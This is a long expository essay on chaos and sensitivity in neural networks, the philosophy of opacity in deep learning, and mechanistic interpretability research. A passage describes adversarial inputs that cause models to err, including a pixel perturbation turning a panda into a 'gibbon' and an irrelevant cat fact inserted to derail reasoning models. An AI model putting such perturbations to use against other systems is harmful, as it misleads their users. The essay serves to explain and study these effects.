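Large weights increase the difference, and the flat parts of the curve shrink it. If χ is 0.8, then 50 layers reduce the difference to about 0.4% of its original size. If χ is 1.2, they enlarge it about 95 times, unless it reaches the size of the signals first. The researchers called the first case the ordered phase and the second the chaotic phase. Very deep networks trained well only when χ was close to 1, because otherwise information about the input either faded or became scrambled.

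This analysis helped engineers choose starting weights, but it describes networks before training. Transformers also differ in design, since each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found that training some small transformers made each layer stretch differences more. The directions that consecutive layers stretched also became less aligned, which presumably offsets part of the growth. The growth also has to stop after the last layer, and language models have between 6 and about 100 layers.

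*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) tracked changes as small as a rounding error through language models. In the early layers, such a change either vanished or grew rapidly. The output stayed constant when the change to the input was below a certain size, which depended on the input. Rounding errors dominated the result for somewhat larger changes, and the real change in the input outweighed them for still larger ones.

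### When one word changes

Rounding errors arise because computers store most fractions inexactly. In standard double precision,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimal. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A large language model does billions of additions for each word.

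A rounding error usually doesn't matter. A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses words, and at zero the software always takes the word with the highest score. If the two best words score 12.3 and 9.8, no rounding error will reverse their order, but if they are almost tied, a rounding error can decide between them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the chosen word then becomes part of the model's input, so everything after it may be different.

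*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports 1,000 replies from Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. There were 80 different versions of the reply, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (words and word fragments). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

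The variation came from changes in batch size. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one person's reply can depend on how many other people are using the model. Many engineers had blamed something like a race condition, in which parallel parts of a chip finish, and so add their numbers, in a varying order. But when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results matched to the last bit.

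Anyone who knew all the requests could have reproduced every reply exactly. Each user simply lacks part of the input.

Thinking Machines rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, but the company hadn't put much effort into making the new routines fast.

Making the replies repeatable doesn't make them less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The near-tie over Feynman's birthplace remains, so a slightly different prompt may change the answer.

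### Prompts and adversarial examples

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured how much the layout of a prompt affects a language model's accuracy. They changed details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer, without altering the meaning. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between layouts on the same task.

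That figure overstates the problem for newer models. In 2025 Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and argued that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Automatic graders often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less across templates and the models' ranking was more stable.

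However, some irrelevant text makes errors much more likely. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from models built for step-by-step reasoning. They searched for sentences that misled a weaker model, then tried them on stronger ones.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. In the best-known one, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda too little for a person to notice, and a network became 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

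Tiny changes throughout a picture can add up to a large change inside a neural network that processes it. A typical colour picture for such a network consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a unit's weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, and every number in the picture changes by 0.004, roughly one level of brightness out of 256. If the changes are randomly up or down, most of their effects cancel, and the unit's total moves by about 0.015. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up to 6, nearly 400 times as much.

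An attacker can find a harmful change that almost never occurs by chance, whereas in a chaotic system nearly any small disturbance grows.

High accuracy doesn't show that a network resists small changes to its input. For a small network, software can sometimes certify that no change below a given size will alter the answer to a particular input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared ten networks that differed only in their seeds. Their certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, with a gap of 83% between the highest and lowest. In an earlier experiment with 50 seeds, the accuracy of an image classifier had a standard deviation of 0.1%. Some of the uncertified networks may still be robust, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that a harmful change exists. But a developer who certifies one network learns little about how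 much robustness could be certified in a network trained with another seed.

### Forecasting the next generation

Developers want to know how good a larger model will be before they pay to train it. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to smaller models, that predict this. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the fit

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling both lowers it to about 1.89. The loss can never fall below 1.69, because even a perfect model couldn't guess every word.

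Loss is easy to forecast because it averages over an enormous number of words and because chance barely affects it, as the runs with different seeds show. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do. A fall from 1.94 to 1.89 means that the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 15% instead of 14%, and nobody can work out from that whether the model can now debug a program.

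The link between loss and skill also varies. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that simple scaling formulas fit results on knowledge tests well across seeds, but did worse on tests that need more reasoning. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the loss on one kind of text predicts the loss on another, but the relationship depends heavily on the training data and very little on model size.

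In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. On some tests, such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Smooth improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Giving partial credit often made the jumps disappear.

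This explains the shape of the curves, but it doesn't make the abilities easy to forecast. Someone who needs a correct answer has no use for eight correct steps out of ten. A forecaster would also have to know in advance which smaller skills to measure and how they combine.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the argument about scoring misses the point. He holds that the abilities belong to the network as a whole and arise from the cooperation of its units, like emergent properties in physics and biology. He may be right, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can predict them. Pressure, for example, belongs to a gas as a whole too, and engineers predict it easily. Sudden changes can also be regular. In the 50 models that van der Wal's team studied, answers stopped looking random at around the thousandth training step, whatever the model's size or random seed.

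Forecasts of what AI would achieve have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, by about 2054. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

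Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts for that year with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

These errors don't look like errors in forecasting a chaotic system, which would fall on both sides of the truth. Todd attributes his own to ordinary misjudgements. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that future progress would fall about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Scaling laws for loss wouldn't have corrected this, since much of the improvement came from later training with rewards and from letting models work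 longer on each problem. Still, the forecasters all considered the same period and much the same evidence, so their shared error is closer to one mistake than to hundreds.

### Which of these effects are chaos?

Some training is chaotic in the strict sense: small differences grow exponentially while the motion stays bounded. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) describes a simple model of training that is chaotic in a formal mathematical sense when the learning rate is large enough. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that small real networks had positive Lyapunov exponents from nearly every starting point at certain learning rates, and that they learned fastest at those same rates. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports that the final state of an image classifier became erratic once the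 steps were large.

The case for chaos in ordinary training is weaker. Kwok's team looked for exponential growth in the distance between their copies during training and didn't find it. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so the weights barely change by then and any chaos is confined to the earlier part of the run. The runs that diverge on one side of Sohl-Dickstein's border aren't chaotic either, because their weights grow without limit.

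The clearest case comes from an unusual way of running a trained language model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed back the average of all the tokens' lists, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, instead of the list for one chosen token. Some recent reasoning methods do the same. The prompt stayed fixed and each new average replaced the last, so the loop worked like the logistic map, but with 896 numbers instead of one. A weighted average always stays within the region the tokens span, so the numbers remain bounded.

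The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, with positive Lyapunov exponents, depending on the temperature and on a fixed offset that Jones added to the network's internal values. This happened in models with half a billion to 72 billion weights. Jones then changed only how the software grouped requests into batches, as a busy server might. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

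How much a small difference grows or shrinks at each step depends on how much the network stretches it, multiplied by how widely the likely tokens are spread and divided by the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, this spread is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.001 when one token has a probability of 99.9%, so nearly all the growth happens when the probabilities are close to tied.

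Jones stresses that ordinary text generation is a different system. It is also sensitive when the top tokens are nearly tied, but choosing a single token removes any difference too small to change the choice, much as the separate positions of Turing's wheel absorb a small error in its angle. The 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical for their first 102 tokens, then split when one choice flipped. At low temperatures, small models often get stuck repeating a phrase, which is the opposite of chaos. Farid found that the longer GPT-2 had been repeating itself, the harder the repetition was to escape, up to a limit.

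## Is the opacity of deep learning different in kind?

An engineer can record every number a chatbot computes when it chooses "Queens, New York" over "New York City" and still not know why the first answer scored higher. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance opacity. Scientists had already encountered it in computer simulations, so philosophers were debating it before deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) became common.

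Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the now-classic definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and on the person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too obvious to mention.

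Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that simulations raised few, if any, new philosophical problems. Frigg and Reiss compared a single pendulum with a double one. For small swings, the angle of a single pendulum at time t is θ₀cos(t√(g/L)), and anyone can see from this formula that a longer arm swings more slowly. For a double pendulum, a computer has to work through thousands of small steps, and it produces a long list of angles. Frigg and Reiss argued that the equations describe the pendulum in the same way in both cases. Humphreys answered that a formula would remove the opacity, so the lack of one makes a difference. Both points seem right, because the symbols mean the same thing in both cases, but nobody can see from the list of angles why an arm flipped over in the seventh second.

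The argument about neural networks repeats this one, except that simulations have moved from the new side to the familiar side.

Humphreys attributed opacity partly to the speed of computers. Creel (2020) objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, yet people can check it afterwards. A long run is harder to check because it has so many steps that reading them all could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who read every step might not know how the steps worked together to produce the result.

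### Three levels

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in programs. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, with particular data on a particular machine.

Suppose a program sorts a list of names by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the two. A user can know this method without having read the code. Someone who knows both the method and the code may still be surprised when the program puts Élodie after Zoe. It compares the numbers that stand for letters, and É has a higher number than Z, but nobody notices until they sort a list that includes such a name.

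The same three questions give different answers for a climate simulation, a database query and a language model:

| | Climate simulation | Database query | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm? | Scientists know the equations for air, sea and ice, but patches blur how the whole works | Textbooks describe the methods for finding and joining rows | Engineers know the training procedure and the arithmetic of each layer, but not the method that the weights carry out |
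| How does the code do it? | Up to a million lines or more, which many people wrote over decades | More than a million lines in PostgreSQL, divided into parts with known jobs | A few hundred lines can run the network, but they don't show what any weight is for |
| What happened this time? | Scientists can save the results and repeat the run, but rarely have room to store every step | PostgreSQL can print the plan, with estimated and actual row counts | The operator can record every number, while the customer sees only text |

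The practical difference appears when someone asks why a system produced a certain result. The shop's query took eight minutes because the optimiser estimated 500 rows and there were 100,000, and an administrator needs no further explanation.

If the Arctic loses its summer ice by 2050 in a climate simulation, scientists can name the processes involved but may not be able to say how much each part of the program contributed. Programmers add kludges, which are local fixes with no basis in theory, to make the parts work together, and then adjust other parts to suit them. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg concluded in 2010 that for some climate models nobody can separate the contributions by any method. Creel thinks it is too early to give up, because partial knowledge also helps. For example, cosmologists found unknown coding errors by running the same calculation through two standard software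 packages and comparing the results.

For the word "Queens", the operator can list the total in every unit of the network. Creel points out that someone who traced all of a network's units could predict its output, but still wouldn't know how much each unit contributed or why the network was right. They would lack knowledge of the learned algorithm, which is the method that the learning algorithm produced during training. Much of the public argument confuses the two. A programmer who insists that people know exactly how chatbots work is usually talking about the learning algorithm and the code, while Amodei was talking about the learned algorithm when he wrote that AI's makers do not understand it.

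### What did the network pick up?

In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke ask whether networks are opaque for the same reason as simulations. Their main example of a simulation comes from ATLAS, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, where a full simulation can involve about a million lines of code. No physicist will ever read all of them, but physicists wrote each part for a purpose, documented much of the code, and test the parts separately and together. The simulation is opaque because it is complex, and physicists can reduce that opacity with effort.

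Training adds a second kind of opacity, which comes from the method. The software repeatedly adjusts the weights without anyone approving the changes, and the finished weights contain no record of them. Laplace's imagined intelligence could still repeat every step, so Boge and Grünke regard both kinds of opacity as human limits rather than limits of knowledge as such.

They are less sure about a third kind, which they call model-opacity. Physicists want to know which feature of the world a network's success depends on. Laplace's intelligence could calculate every output and still not know this, because no algorithm can derive a physical explanation from a network's outputs.

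In 2018 Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek tried to find out what such a network had learned. They simulated collisions that produced an electron and its antiparticle, in some cases from a hypothetical new particle and in others from a known process, and used a network to distinguish the two kinds. The obvious clue was mass, because the new particle's collisions cluster around one value.

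To remove this clue, the physicists sorted the collisions of each kind into groups by mass and weighted each collision by 1 divided by the number in its group. If one group has 900 collisions and another has 100, each group then has a total weight of 1, and the cluster disappears. They scored the network by how often it ranked a random collision of the new kind above a random one of the known kind, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For one version of the new particle, removing the mass clue lowered the score to about 0.5. For another, the score stayed above 0.6 until the physicists also removed information about the particles' angles.

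Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* (2025), concludes that the network must have discovered these quantities itself. This is slightly too strong, because the experiment shows that the network relied on information about mass, but not that anything inside it represents mass. The method also depended on the physicists knowing which clues to remove. They had a short list of candidates because they had created the particle in a simulation. If a network picked up a pattern that no physicist had thought of, nobody would know to remove it.

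Boge and Grünke still conclude that none of these kinds of opacity is unique to machine learning. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light, in nanometres, fit the formula

364.5 × n²/(n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5, …

This gives 656, 486 and 434 for the first three lines. Balmer had no explanation for the pattern, and physicists had none until Niels Bohr's model of the atom in 1913.

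By 2022 Boge had changed his position and argued that AI does add a new dimension of opacity. He restated this in 2025, saying that people may not know what a network has found in the data, in addition to not knowing how it works. The Balmer case helps show what could be new. Nobody knew why Balmer's formula worked, but physicists could read it, so they knew which pattern needed explaining and Bohr could try to explain it. With a network, scientists may have accurate predictions but no statement of the pattern behind them.

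### Numbers without labels

Each symbol in the pendulum formula has an assigned meaning. L is the length of the arm, so a physicist who changes it knows what the change represents. Nobody assigns meanings to a network's weights, and even in a small network it may not be obvious what each unit is for.

Consider a network that receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

a = max(0, x + y)

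b = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = a − 2b

If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. If only one is 1, then a is 1 and b is 0, so the output is 1. If both are 1, then a is 2 and b is 1, so the output is 0. The network computes XOR, which Rule 30 also uses. It takes about a minute to work out that a counts the 1s and b detects when there are two.

Another network computes the same function using the formula max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x). One of its units outputs 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0, and the other only when y is 1 and x is 0. Someone who tested both networks on every possible input couldn't tell which was which. Knowing what a network computes is therefore not enough to know how it does so, and a person could be ignorant of either or both.

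The example also shows that people can understand a network with unlabeled units by working out what the units mean, if there are few enough of them. How far this works for large networks is an empirical question.

### Is a trained model software?

*AI Is Not Software* (Manheim, 2024) argues that people misunderstand AI because they treat it as software. Programmers decide what a program should do, write instructions and check each part with unit tests, which compare its results with answers worked out beforehand. If a test fails, they edit the code. A generative AI model produces its output from numbers that "no human has directly chosen, or even seen". No specification lists what the model should be able to do, so developers discover its abilities by trying it. To change its behaviour, they train it further or change the prompt instead of finding a faulty line. Manheim compares the model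 to a wedding photograph, which people take, edit and store with software although it isn't software itself.

Readers replied that the weights are data and that the program that uses them is still software. One pointed out that people do blame a camera's software for bad photographs, since modern cameras generate part of the picture. Another said that calling AI "software" is like calling a human being "chemistry", which is true but seldom helps explain what the person did.

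The programmer who writes as Internet of Bugs starts from the same distinction but draws the opposite conclusion. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* attacks the claim that AI is "grown, not crafted", a phrase from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The websites of NASA and Rolling Stone both run on WordPress but look different because their data differ. A chatbot likewise consists of code that people wrote and a huge collection of numbers. Internet of Bugs argues that people who say AI is grown compare the chatbot's data with other programs' code, when they should compare data with data. Plenty of other data are grown too. For example, a search engine collects billions of pages and calculates an index from them. Nobody understands a large index either, although a person could work out a small one.

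Manheim and Internet of Bugs agree on most of the facts. Both accept that people wrote the code and that nobody chose the weights, so whether the weights count as software is mostly a question of how we define "software". But we can test the claim that a search index is opaque in the same way as a set of weights.

### Tracing an index entry and a weight

The simplest search index lists, for each word, the pages that contain it. Suppose page 1 reads "pendulum swings" and page 2 reads "weather swings". The index is then:

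```
pendulum   1
swings     1, 2
weather    2
```

Anyone can check an entry by opening the page it lists. If page 1 disappears, the entry for "pendulum" goes, "swings" keeps only page 2, and nothing else changes. The crawler, the program that collects the pages, can visit them in any order and the index will be the same. A real index is far too long to read, but like a telephone directory, it isn't mysterious, because every entry has a known meaning and source.

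Suppose a single weight w starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the number in the example. If the examples are 4 and then 8, w goes to 2 and then to 5. In the opposite order, it goes to 4 and stays there. The order affects the finished weight, but the weight doesn't show what the order was. Still, anyone who kept a record could divide the 5 between the two examples. The 4 contributed 1, because it was halved twice, and the 8 contributed 4, because it was halved once.

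In a network with more than one layer, this division breaks down. Suppose the output is u × v × x, where u and v are weights in successive layers, and the error is the squared difference from a target t. The slope for u is then

2(uvx − t)vx.

The update to u contains v, which earlier examples have already changed, so how much one example moves u depends on the examples before it. We can no longer calculate each example's contribution separately and add them up. The product causes the same problem here as in Rule 30.

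Researchers could also retrain the network without a certain page and see what changes. But Kwok and colleagues found that altering one weight at the start of training can lead to a different network, so removing a page may change nearly every weight for reasons that have little to do with the page's content. Researchers can estimate a page's influence on an answer, or average over many training runs. The source is sometimes plain, as when a model reproduces a poem word for word, but there is no general rule for tracing a weight back to a page.

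The analogy fails for a plain index but does better for other parts of a search engine. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, gave each page a score that depended on the scores of the pages linking to it, and so indirectly on much of the web. Nobody could trace such a score to one page, but it had a definite meaning, roughly the chance that someone clicking links at random would be on the page being scored. The equations also had only one solution, which the calculation reached from any starting guess. In 2019 Google announced that it was also using BERT, a neural language model, to interpret searches. Such a network can make a modern search engine opaque in the same way as a chatbot.

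### Results that nobody can follow

A better argument for continuity is that scientists have long relied on calculations nobody could follow. Since the 1940s physicists have run Monte Carlo simulations, which use large numbers of random trials. For example, one can estimate π by scattering a million points at random over a square and finding the share that land inside the largest circle that fits in it, which should be close to π/4. Nobody will look at the points one by one, but the estimate is still useful.

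In this case, however, we know why the method works, so we understand why we can trust the result even though the individual steps are opaque. Statistical theory gives a typical error of about 0.0016 for a million points, and four times as many points would halve it. No comparable theorem gives a language model's error rate on a new kind of question.

Measuring instruments are closer to neural networks in this respect. Boge notes that even manufacturers usually know only up to a point how their instruments work in detail, and that combining parts from several makers adds uncertainty. After engineers installed a new layer in the ATLAS detector, physicists mapped the layer's material, down to the capacitors on its surface, by studying how particles collided with it. The map made later measurements more accurate. On this view, a neural network is another instrument that its makers have to study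 after they build it.

In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser finds the idea of opacity in much older writing. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the number of people who help to supply an ordinary labourer's possessions "exceeds all computation". During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of large mathematical tables among many human computers, each of whom needed to understand only one step. Charles Babbage later modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement. A master mathematician could in principle check Prony's whole process, but nobody could do that for the economy Smith described.

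Anyone can check a language model's arithmetic, as with Prony's tables, and, like the economy, it combines those steps in ways nobody planned. The comparison with the economy is limited, because an economist can ask a weaver or a merchant why they did something, whereas a chatbot's answer to such a question is another output that needs explaining.

### Which features make a network opaque?

People have blamed the opacity of neural networks on their size, continuous numbers, nonlinearity, unlabelled parts, and step-by-step training. One way to decide between these explanations is to add one of the features to a model that everyone can follow and see whether people can still follow it.

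Continuous numbers and thresholds pass this test easily. For example, a 20% tax on income above £10,000 is max(0, 0.2x − 2,000), where x is income. Millions of taxpayers cope with this calculation, which is the kind that one unit of a network performs. Unlabelled parts were manageable in the XOR network.

A model doesn't have to be a neural network to be opaque, because size alone can make it so. Suppose a spam filter gives every word a score, adds up the scores in an email and blocks the email if the total is too high. The filter has no layers or hidden units, and with ten words it is easy to follow. With a million words and a long email, the only full explanation may be that 4,000 small scores outweighed 3,900 others, which nobody can take in.

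It can remain clear how the filter got its scores, however large the filter is. If each score depends only on how often the word occurs in spam and in other email, anyone can recalculate it, and the order of the emails makes no difference. Even a tiny network's weights can be harder to trace, because they can depend on the order of the examples, which the developer may not have recorded. Large size makes a finished model hard to follow, and order-dependent training makes it hard to tell how the model was produced, but neither problem is unique to neural networks.

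But considering these features one at a time may miss their combined effect. The user of the enormous spam filter can still find exactly how much the word "prize" added to the total. The XOR network's units had no labels, but there were only two. A large language model has billions of unlabelled parts whose effects depend on one another, so a person can't take in the whole or rely on any one part having a fixed meaning. Other machine learning methods can also combine these features, but a plain index, a database query and the spam filter don't.

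### When opacity does harm

Opacity matters little when people can check a result without looking inside the system that suggested it. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind studied whether the geometric measurements of a knot, a closed loop in space, were related to its signature, a whole number calculated using algebra. A network trained to predict the signature from the measurements was right about 78% of the time, which suggested a connection, and three of the measurements mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians used these three to guess a formula, found knots that violated it, corrected it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't involve the network, so people can accept the theorem without understanding how the network works.

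The situation is very different when nobody can check afterwards. At CMS, another experiment at CERN, about 600 million particle collisions occur every second, and the equipment keeps the data from about 100 of them. Creel reports that physicists considered using deep learning to choose which data to keep, and that some called the idea "a nightmare". If a network wrongly discarded signs of an unknown particle, the data would be gone, and physicists might never learn that they had missed anything.

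Many uses lie between these. AlphaFold2, a DeepMind network, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. By Boge's figures, it has predicted more than 200 million structures, compared with about 300,000 established by experiment. A chemist who needs one structure can test the prediction in a laboratory. The prediction is much less help to a biologist who wants to know why proteins fold as they do, because even a correct prediction doesn't describe the mechanism.

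The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity isn't the main obstacle to this kind of understanding. She thinks scientists can learn from a model without knowing how it works if they have good evidence connecting it to what it is supposed to describe. Boge replies that this isn't enough, because scientists may not know what the network has extracted from the data. They may both be right about different cases. A physicist who already suspects that mass is the important clue can look for evidence of it, but someone who doesn't yet have the right concept can't tell what to look for.

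### Is there a simple explanation to find?

Some of the disagreement is about the word "opacity". Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* notes that people sometimes apply it to the computational parts of an AI system and sometimes to the model as a whole. They may also use it for either a property of the system or the situation of the people trying to understand it. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) argues that the best remedy depends on where the opacity comes from. For example, a company can end the secrecy around a model by publishing its weights, but this won't reveal the algorithm the model has learned.

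People who agree on every fact in this dispute could still disagree about whether the opacity of deep learning is "different in kind", because the phrase can mean more than one thing. Boge and Grünke call the opacity of machine learning different in kind from that of simulations, and in the same paper call it continuous with the opacity of other technology. These claims are compatible because the first is about where the opacity comes from and the second is about whether anything like it existed before.

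Whether a trained network has a simple explanation is a question of fact. Wolfram, who proposed computational irreducibility, suspects that trained networks often have none. He writes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024) that nobody knows, at a fundamental level, why neural networks work. To investigate, he replaced them with much simpler systems, such as grids of cells that follow rules like those of his cellular automata. He made small random changes to the rules and kept the changes that didn't make the result worse. Many of the systems learned their tasks, but the patterns that produced the results looked nothing like an engineer's design.

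Wolfram concludes that machine learning samples from the enormous variety of complicated things that simple rules can do and keeps whatever happens to suit the task, rather than building orderly mechanisms. If he is right, researchers may lack a short explanation of how a network works because no explanation is much shorter than the full calculation.

Wolfram's models make this believable, but they don't establish it for large networks. Irreducibility rules out a faster way to calculate a network's output, but someone may still be able to explain what a part of the network is for. Wolfram also allows for pockets of reducibility.

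The task also constrains what training can find. A network that has to add numbers it has never seen probably needs something close to a general method, which people may be able to describe. But if it has to remember thousands of unrelated facts about towns and birthdays, it may contain no method much simpler than the facts themselves. A language model does both, so some of its behaviour may have a short explanation even if the rest does not.

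## How much of a trained network can now be understood?

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small trained transformer network does clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. The network's clock had 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 possible sums. The team trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had apparently memorised its examples. Thousands of training steps later, it began to get the others right too, and eventually it made almost no mistakes.

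### Addition by rotation

By then, the network was treating each number as an angle. A number a lies at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 360° × k/113 for some whole number k. The first layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), its horizontal and vertical position on the circle, and does the same for b. The middle of the network then approximately multiplies these values to get the position of the sum:

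cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A sum above 112 just goes round the circle again, so the network never has to work out a remainder. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is highest when c is correct. With k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network instead used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

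This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing any one of the five circles made the errors much worse, while removing other frequencies did not. The team could also see the circles forming long before the accuracy on new sums jumped. But nobody could have used this to forecast the jump, because the measurement required knowing the method the network eventually learned.

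This account doesn't cover every network that learns the task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that some similar networks find the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies towards 3, and the midpoint between 7 and 11 lies towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

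Extending the explanation to a harder task, combining shuffles of a few objects, was more difficult. Two teams published conflicting accounts of how such networks work. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to turn these accounts into proofs of the networks' accuracy and got no useful guarantee from either. With a revised account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained, in 30% of the time needed to test every input. The earlier explanations had experimental support but were still incomplete, even though these networks are tiny compared with any chatbot.

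### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Nanda's team knew exactly what the task was and could guess that trigonometry might help. Nobody has an equally exact description of what a language model does, so researchers usually start with its parts. They call the units neurons, and say that a neuron fires when its output is far from zero. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run a lot of text through the network, collect the passages that make it fire most strongly, and look for what they have in common.

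Individual neurons were often hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 by how clearly a person could say what each one represented, and the median score was 0.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 viewed alone therefore responds to an odd mixture of cats and chairs. Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million such pairs, so this scheme can store far more concepts than there are neurons. But a cat on a chair would make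 all three neurons fire, which also signals bread, so the scheme works only if few concepts are present at once.

To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns the neurons' outputs into a much longer list of numbers, each called a feature, and then rebuilds the original outputs from that list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while keeping nearly all the features at zero. In the 2023 study, the median feature scored 12 out of 14.

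### Tracing a reply from Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how they work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons. They then calculated, one prompt at a time, how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others and the final scores. Finally, they dropped the minor contributions and grouped related features by hand.

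One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly completed with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". This suggests that the model did more than recall a similar sentence it had memorised. The diagram also showed a direct route from Dallas to "Austin".

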